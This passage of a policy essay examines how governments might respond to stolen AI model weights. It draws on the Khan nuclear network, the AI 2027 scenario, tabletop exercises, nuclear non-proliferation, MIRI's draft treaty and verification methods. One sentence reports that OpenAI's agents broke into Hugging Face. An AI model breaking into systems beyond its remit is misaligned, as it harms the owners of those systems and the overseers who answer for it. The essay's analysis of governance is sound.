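American intelligence had infiltrated the network by 2000, and officials still disagree about whether it waited too long to act. The Los Angeles Times article *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* quotes John Wolf, then the US official in charge of non-proliferation, who called the case a textbook example of government doing things right. George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment saw no benefit in having waited, since Iran and North Korea had been buying in the meantime. A government that found a stolen model on a foreign server would face the same choice between watching and intervening. Watching might reveal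 the buyers, but a buyer could obtain the whole model within hours.

North Korea kept its centrifuges through years of negotiation and sanctions. In 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist a hall that it said held 2,000 of them. Iran has developed at least ten centrifuge models from what it received. Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, cautioned that the full extent of Khan's transfers was unknown, including whether he had other customers.

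Much of this would probably apply to a stolen AI. The thief was an insider at a contractor, the owner kept its designs and could not get the copies back, and a nuclear-armed state protected the culprit. Losing a shipment hurt Libya badly because it had bought a programme that it could not build itself, whereas Iran had engineers who could work from drawings. A group that depends on hired experts and rented chips would be as vulnerable as Libya was, but China, with its own laboratories and chips, would be in a far stronger position than Iran was.

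But Khan's customers needed thousands of precisely made parts, which took years to manufacture and had to travel by ship. Model weights can be sent across borders electronically, and each buyer can make perfect copies for others. Chips are the only part of the trade that customs officers can seize, and most of the world's AI chips are in lawful use. The *BBC China* operation still did some good almost thirty years after the original theft, but if a response to a stolen model took even three years, anyone could probably download an equally capable model by then.

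### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story of how superhuman AI might arrive, and draws on about 25 tabletop exercises. In the story, Chinese spies think they can steal model weights from OpenBrain, the fictional leading American AI company, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders therefore have to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one that they may be unable to steal. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms.

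An AI that monitors OpenBrain's traffic notices the transfer, and the company tells the White House. The government puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team to prevent another theft. The president also authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, the Chinese company that received the model. The attacks do no serious immediate damage, because China has already put 40% of its AI compute at a heavily guarded site with no outside connections. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

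By August, DeepCent has trained the stolen model further but is two months behind OpenBrain. It is progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks chips. The US government tightens chip controls and asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres as a last resort. In China, some officials want to steal the weights again, while others urge action against Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips. The theft has temporarily narrowed the gap and made war more likely.

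Parts of this draw on polls. Dean, one of the five authors, reports that 21 of 27 workshop participants agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. He raised the 46.9% chance of discovery within a month because the government in the story is already paying close attention. He also estimated that American sabotage would slow Chinese AI research by 3% in April 2027, 10% in August and 40% in December, as American hacking AIs pulled ahead. Participants thought that for sabotage to add a month to the American lead within three months, the American AI would have to manage hacking tasks about 23 times as long as those the Chinese AI could manage.

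People who attend workshops on AI security are probably more worried about theft than most experts, and only ten of them were asked about sabotage. The story also makes attribution easy. It describes the signs of a state operation as "unmistakable", and AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a follow-up from January 2026, also describes the theft of Agent-2 as "not subtle". If China stole the weights quietly, the president might not know there was anything to retaliate for until DeepCent suddenly improved, and even then DeepCent could credit its own engineers.

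Critics mostly objected to how quickly AI advances in the story. Forecasters at FutureSearch expected superhuman programming AI to take longer because of research bottlenecks, companies' commercial priorities and government intervention. They found the scenario far-fetched at the time, but a year later one of them thought many of its predictions were "scarily close" to reality. One of the story's authors conceded in an online discussion that China might well steal a later model too, and said that leaving this out had been a close decision.

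The authors have since revised their dates. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised this to between 70 and 90%. The theft comes 22 months after the scenario's publication, so at 70 to 90% of the predicted pace it would fall between about spring and the end of 2027. This calculation adjusts only for the pace of progress, and a theft also depends on what China's leaders decide.

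The August update also found that China did not seem to have merged its AI companies or made AI its overriding priority, as the story had it do in mid-2026. Without a single fortified site, Chinese developers would be easier targets for American hackers after a theft, and each would have fewer chips to use the stolen model. The update also doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached SL3, as the story assumed, because neither was secure against current AI agents, though their model weights might be better protected than the rest of their systems.

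### What officials did in exercises

Several exercises in 2025 and 2026 tested parts of the problem, although they began with crises other than a stolen model. In RAND's "Day After AGI" series, participants act as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions in which China launched a $200 billion programme to build human-level AI within 12 months. Participants who thought that whoever built it first would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses, even at some risk to stability with China. Those who worried more about AI safety were more willing to seek an understanding with Beijing. After a theft, the choice between patching and sabotage might likewise depend more on what officials already believed about AI than on the evidence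 about the theft.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus had escaped and caused a pandemic, and several states and groups were racing to get similar weapons. Participants disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or go after the people who might misuse them. Restricting a model does much less once someone has stolen it, so a state would then have to rely mostly on going after those people. Participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help no matter who held the model.

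An exercise with German, Dutch and French officials came closest to simulating a model copy that nobody can recall. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had 15 to 20 officials in each country play cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. At first the ministers could put pressure on the developer, but they lost that leverage when an equally capable open-weight model appeared with few safeguards. Officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis because they had no agreed threshold for one. They also did not know which critical systems were most exposed, so they could not decide what to protect first.

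Governments could settle some of this in advance. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, offer questions to guide decisions about AI-enabled cyberattacks, covering diplomacy, policing, finance, trade, intelligence and military action. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, complains that prosecutors catch spies only after they have gained access, and supports a bill that would have the NSA write an "AI Security Playbook" with contingency plans. For a stolen model, such a plan would have to specify who can order emergency patching before anyone has identified the thief, and how much proof the president needs before acting against the thief's computers.

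## How far would nuclear-style non-proliferation work for AI?

Nobody can take back a stolen or published model, so governments have good reason to want a system that keeps dangerous AI from spreading. People most often suggest copying the system that limits nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) credits that system with keeping the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. An AI version would be harder to enforce, mainly because every bomb needs rare material, while storing and running a copied model takes only a disk and a couple of servers.

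### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, is a bargain between countries that had the bomb and countries that did not. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all tested a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to help anyone else get the bomb, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, these members may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and members that have the technology agree to help them. Almost every country has joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

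The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to acquire them. Much of its work is accounting. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships 280. It should have 520 left. If inspectors measure only 505, they will want to know where the other 15 went, because the IAEA treats about 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. Cameras and seals help them tell whether anyone has moved material between visits.

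Exporters also restrict what they sell. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for selling nuclear materials and equipment.

Powerful states put pressure on countries that might break the rules. South Korea and Taiwan both had secret nuclear weapons programmes in the 1970s, and the United States used their dependence on its protection to make them stop.

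### What it achieved

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than 60 years later, only India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have joined the original five. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. Many countries that could have built a bomb did not want one, because it would have been expensive and provocative, or because an ally's weapons already protected them. By contrast, nearly every government wants more AI.

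Inspectors also largely missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme until 1991, because they concentrated on sites that governments had declared. Soon afterwards, they found in North Korea how hard it is to check that a declaration is complete. The IAEA then gained broader inspection powers through an agreement called the Additional Protocol, but only in countries that accept it. Allison and Herzog note that each big improvement in detection came after a crisis, such as the discovery of the Khan network. A non-proliferation regime that improved this slowly would struggle to keep up with AI, which changes every few months.

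Enforcement has also taken decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The institute says these efforts worked to some extent because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

### The proposal for AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose a non-proliferation regime with three parts. Governments would track advanced chips to know where each one is and who controls it. AI companies would secure their weights against theft. They would also build safeguards into deployed models so that customers could not easily get help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. The regime is aimed at terrorists and small hostile states. For great powers, the strategy relies on the threat of mutual sabotage (MAIM).

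Chip controls, weight security and model safeguards each cover some of the gaps in the others. Chip controls will not stop a gang that needs only two servers, so companies also have to guard the weights. Guarding the weights does not stop a paying customer from misusing a model, so the model also needs safeguards. But a single developer outside the regime could undermine all three by publishing an equally capable model.

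Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rival powers share an interest in keeping powerful AI from terrorists. A terrorist group with a powerful model might attack Shanghai as readily as Chicago. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent by working together on the NPT while aiming thousands of warheads at each other. Chinese leaders have at least said they agree. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, reports that in September Xi Jinping told President Trump that their countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to China's account of the meeting. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have also run a dialogue between American and Chinese experts, who have written a set of essays on whether their governments could coordinate against misuse by non-state actors.

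The shared interest is much less clear for small hostile states, because the two powers disagree about which states are hostile. North Korea, which has the hackers to steal a model and the money to run it, is China's treaty ally. China is also widely believed to have given Pakistan a nuclear bomb design in the early 1980s, before China joined the NPT, because a stronger Pakistan was useful against India. Washington and Beijing could probably agree that a terrorist cult should not have a model that can design pathogens, but they would find it much harder to agree about Iran.

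### Comparing the two technologies

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, for every bomb | Advanced chips, by the tens of thousands or more to train a frontier model but only about 16 to run a copy |
| Copying | Each bomb needs its own material | Anyone with the weights can make perfect copies |
| Visibility | Plants that make the material are hard to hide; a workshop that assembles the bomb is easier | Large data centres are easy to see; two servers are not |
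| Civilian value | Electricity, medicine and research | Useful in almost every industry |
| Ownership | Governments own the weapons and closely control the fuel | Private companies own most of the models and chips |
| Cost over time | A bomb still needs kilograms of the same material | The cost of a given ability falls quickly |
| Harm from one use | Can destroy a city | Usually none; help with a few tasks, such as making a pandemic virus, could be catastrophic |

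Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue against the comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel that gives some countries nuclear materials for energy and denies them to others that want weapons. A cartel works only if its members control something nobody can get elsewhere. In their view, AI has no such input. Chips come closest, but smugglers already move them in large numbers, and Chinese companies may eventually make equally good ones.

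The argument is stronger for running models than for training them. A shortage of chips has delayed Chinese developers, so export controls evidently have some effect on who can build a frontier model. But no plausible export control could keep 16 chips away from a determined criminal group.

Copying causes a deeper problem because it defeats the accounting that nuclear inspectors rely on. If 15 kilograms of plutonium are stolen from a plant, its stock falls by that amount, but a company whose model weights are stolen still has the originals, and the copy may be anywhere. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that capable models which run on local hardware have also made it impossible to detect misuse or verify how a model is being used. It concludes that an approach based on nuclear verification is no longer sufficient. That is right for a model already in private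 hands, though inspectors could still find a data centre large enough to train the next one.

Nuclear inspectors face a milder version of this problem. Allison and Herzog explain that a country can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory, so inspectors concentrate on the earlier stage, when it makes the material. An AI regime would likewise have to concentrate on training. But a trained model never runs out, whereas a country that has used up or surrendered its plutonium has to make more before it can build another bomb.

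AI's civilian value makes strict rules more disruptive than they are for nuclear technology. Most countries can manage without enriching uranium, but a limit on advanced AI would affect their hospitals, banks and software companies. Civilian use of AI also gives countries an easy way to prepare for breaking the rules. Allison and Herzog describe "hedging", in which a state builds up nuclear skills under a lawful civilian programme and puts off the decision to make a bomb. With AI, any country that has a large cloud-computing industry is hedging, even if it doesn't intend to.

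Horowitz and Kahn also point out that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI depends on how good it is. They allow that superintelligence might change this, but consider the idea ambiguous and unproven. They are probably right about governments comparing their economies or armies with a rival's. For a terrorist group, the value may be closer to all or nothing, because a model either gets the group past the step where it was stuck or it doesn't.

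Horowitz and Kahn recommend bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for widely used products and services, rather than an IAEA for AI. These are good models for the safety of medical software or self-driving cars. They would do little about a stolen model, because airlines obey aviation rules so that they can land abroad, and a ransomware gang has no similar reason to comply.

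### Why controls on AI weaken with time

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how a capability spreads even if nobody steals or publishes anything. A developer spends money on chips, which carry out a certain number of calculations, and algorithms turn those calculations into a model of a certain quality. In their notation:

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

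Here i is the money invested in computation, fₕ converts that money into calculations, and fₐ converts the calculations into performance, p. Both conversions improve every year. The computation that chips provided per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. With better algorithms, the computation needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

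At those rates, over four years, better chips would halve the cost twice and better algorithms would halve it another 5.3 times or so. Together they would cut it by a factor of about 160, from $1,000 to about $6. That is very close to the actual fall in the cost of training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish an "access effect", in which more people can afford a given level of performance, from a "performance effect", in which everyone gets a better model for the same money. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that cost $1 billion to train, and costs fall at the rate above. After a little over three and a half years, an organisation with $10 million could build a model with that ability. By then, the original developer could spend another $1 billion and get what would once have cost $100 billion.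 The largest developers therefore stay ahead and usually encounter dangerous abilities first, but those abilities eventually spread to everyone else. Language models may not follow the rates for image recognition exactly, but GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and matching it two years later reportedly cost a tenth of that.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes between controlling the frontier and controlling a fixed capability in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A government that wants to limit who can build the most powerful models can watch the largest data centres, because frontier models will go on needing them. But keeping terrorists from getting help with smallpox means restricting a fixed level of ability, and the computer needed to reach that level gets smaller and cheaper every year.

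She asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. She writes that AI that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. A regime that tried to keep up would have to search more and more homes and offices, and it would still miss a growing amount.

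The objection applies to Hendrycks and colleagues because they want to keep dangerous models from malicious actors indefinitely. Toner says that when she presses others who call for non-proliferation, many want something closer to a delay of a year or two.

### What a delay can buy

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's arrival at the frontier and its wide availability. During that time, governments and companies can prepare because they know what attackers will soon be able to do. Against hacking, they could help power grids and hospitals improve their security, use the newest models in defensive software, and plan how to recover from a large attack. Against biological attacks, they could screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, develop vaccines that work against many viruses, and build better systems for spotting outbreaks.

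Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already urged this kind of preparation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), as a complement to limiting the spread of AI. They argued that limits become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and also block useful applications. The International Center for Law & Economics goes further, expecting the defence against AI misuse to look more like cybersecurity or fraud prevention than non-proliferation. It warns that too much focus on denying access could weaken American security.

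Delay is still useful, even if attackers eventually get the model. Suppose a new model can find flaws in hospital software. The software's makers take a month to write fixes, and hospitals then install them at a steady rate over ten months. If attackers get an equivalent model after six months, half the hospitals will be protected. After nine months, 80% will be, and after eleven months all of them. Toner supports limited measures to delay the spread of models, including the existing practice of keeping the best ones private until similar models become openly available some months later.

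The delay is long enough if it lasts until the slowest defence that matters is in place, and the time needed varies widely between threats. A browser maker can send an update to most users within weeks, but a hospital may keep using a scanner for ten years after its maker has stopped issuing fixes. New vaccine factories take years to build, and many countries would need a new law to require DNA companies to screen their orders.

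If others could catch up only by waiting for training costs to fall, defenders would have a buffer of more than three and a half years in the example of the billion-dollar model. But rivals with large budgets publish their weights much sooner, and recent estimates put open-weight models only three to seven months behind the frontier. That may be enough time to fix security flaws in a browser, but it is far too short to prepare for a new biological threat. Theft could shorten the buffer further without the defenders knowing.

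There are two ways to lengthen the time available to prepare before a dangerous ability spreads. One is to delay the spread by securing model weights better and publishing models with dangerous abilities later. The other is to start preparing earlier. Toner praises trials that measure how much models help people with biological weapons, because a clear forecast lets governments act before the ability has fully arrived. Pilz and colleagues want large developers to share such results with governments. The time also has to be used well. The companies with early access to Claude Mythos Preview could use it to look for software flaws, but a small hospital without access benefited only if its suppliers found and fixed the flaws in its software.

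Toner admits that the approach could fail. A new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Several threats might also arrive together, during an economic or political crisis. Having a better model than the attackers does not solve every problem either, and Pilz and colleagues warn that biology may greatly favour the attacker. Toner also limits her argument to people misusing AI, and is less hopeful that society could adapt to an AI that escaped human control.

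### MIRI's draft treaty

Fear of losing control of AI led MIRI to draft the most detailed treaty proposed so far, with a full text and commentary. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that stops everyone, themselves included, from building more powerful AI until researchers know how to do it safely. MIRI thinks this could take decades.

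The treaty measures a training run by the total number of calculations it uses.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ calculations | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | Free |

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Scher and colleagues chose cautious limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will make small training runs more powerful over time.

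Nobody would be allowed to keep chips with more than the combined power of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does 10¹⁵ calculations a second and training uses 40% of that, the set would take about 18 days to reach the lower limit and five years to reach the upper one. Someone could therefore use an unmonitored set to secretly train a small model, but not a large one.

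A gang that already had stolen weights could also keep running them without exceeding the chip limit. Toner's distinction applies here too, since the treaty is designed to control the frontier and would do much less about abilities that have already spread.

It would also restrict research, since companies could otherwise keep improving their models with better algorithms. Members would limit exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. They could impose sanctions and visa bans on a country that refused to comply, and disrupt a dangerous project if they had to.

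Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their agreement the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. They also say the political will does not yet exist. But they doubt a smaller agreement would last. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the two countries stopped together without enforcing the rules elsewhere, some other developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

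### What inspectors could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines ways to locate chips, to show that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and to confirm that a model's safety test results are genuine.

Inspectors could locate chips by starting with the few companies that make them, following the sales records, and comparing the result with the chips they find at each site. This is the closest AI equivalent to nuclear accounting. The starting count would be hard to establish, because companies have already sold millions of chips and Epoch AI's estimates of the number smuggled into China range from 290,000 H100-equivalents to more than five times that. Scher and colleagues would also use intelligence reports, electricity records, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

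Checking what the chips are doing is harder. During a conventional training run, thousands of chips continually exchange large amounts of data, while a group of servers answering customers' questions sends little to other groups. Inspectors could therefore measure the traffic between groups or physically limit it. But developers now do part of their training by having a model attempt a task many times and rewarding the good attempts, and much of that work looks like answering questions. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips at first, then replacing some visits with tamper-resistant devices on the chips once such devices exist.

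A safety test proves little if the developer tests one model and sells another. Inspectors could calculate a short code from the model's file of weights when they test it, then calculate the code again from the model in use. If anyone had changed even one weight, the codes would almost certainly differ. Matching codes would show that the model in use was the one tested, but not that the test was good.

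None of these checks would reveal a better algorithm. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers need compute to test their ideas and that few people can advance the frontier. Both facts would help inspectors verify limits on research, because they would have fewer machines to watch and fewer people to interview. Automated research would reduce that advantage, because an AI that does the work of 100 researchers leaves 100 fewer people who might report a violation.

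Inspection also conflicts with security. A foreign inspector inside an AI company might be a spy, and the measures that protect weights from China would also keep out Chinese inspectors. Nuclear plants have a similar problem, but plutonium cannot be copied as weights can. A proposal in AI Frontiers would have the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies without waiting for new monitoring technology. This would require much more trust than the two governments have shown.

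### American and Chinese talks in 2026

The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI, though not about anything like MIRI's treaty. On 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks left out export controls on chips. Those controls are the main tool of an American non-proliferation policy.

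At their summit in Washington that week, Trump and Xi agreed to the alert channel and to a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House said both sides would use Trump's new term for AI, "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still uses "AI". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating.

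The channel could be useful after an accident like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If they had broken into a Chinese company, Washington could have quickly called Beijing to explain that it was not an American attack. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. A government might prefer not to reveal that one of its laboratories had just had its model weights stolen.

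In November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange comes closest to non-proliferation, because better tests would warn both countries of a dangerous ability before it spread. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the dialogue's planned November session took place.

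Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this would work. It is hard to see how anyone could verify the agreement, since the decision to launch would take place inside a secret command system.

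Trump and Xi have shown little interest in binding limits on AI. In September both rejected calls from people in the American technology industry to slow its development, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI in Shenzhen, while Xi asked for cooperation on safety. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

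### Reasons to spread AI, and to refuse a treaty

Both governments also want the world to use their countries' AI. In July 2025 Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Companies that sell chips abroad often argue that China will make the sale if they don't. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Toner called this argument disconnected from what China can supply. She was discussing a reported plan to send hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates. The argument may become stronger as Huawei's chips improve.

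In principle, exports and controls can work together. The NPT offers countries nuclear technology in return for inspections, and Washington could similarly sell chips on condition that buyers let inspectors check how the chips are used. India's 1974 nuclear test shows the risk, because Canada had supplied the reactor and asked that it be used peacefully, but had no good way to enforce this once the reactor was running.

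China's open-weight releases are harder to reconcile with a non-proliferation regime. They win Chinese companies users around the world and let customers supply their own chips. But each release ends the adaptation buffer for whatever dangerous abilities the model has. A regime would have to persuade Beijing to hold back some of its companies' most successful products. Washington would have to hold back American models too, though the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged developers to publish their weights.

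Other countries may see a non-proliferation regime as a way to keep them permanently behind. India refused to sign the NPT partly for this reason, and its foreign minister later called the system "nuclear apartheid". The five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament, but more than 50 years later all of them still have nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty to ban nuclear weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it.

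The European Commission has already made a similar complaint about AI. It objected publicly after the Biden administration's export rule, which also covered chips and has since been withdrawn, left 17 European Union members, including Poland, off its list of favoured countries.

MIRI's treaty is fairer than the NPT in one way, because the leading countries would stop as well. But the United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement, and they would decide when to admit others. Scher and colleagues justify this arrangement by the two countries' power and the need to change the rules quickly. The treaty would offer its other members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. India would give up the chance to build its own frontier models in return for access that Washington or Beijing might later withdraw.
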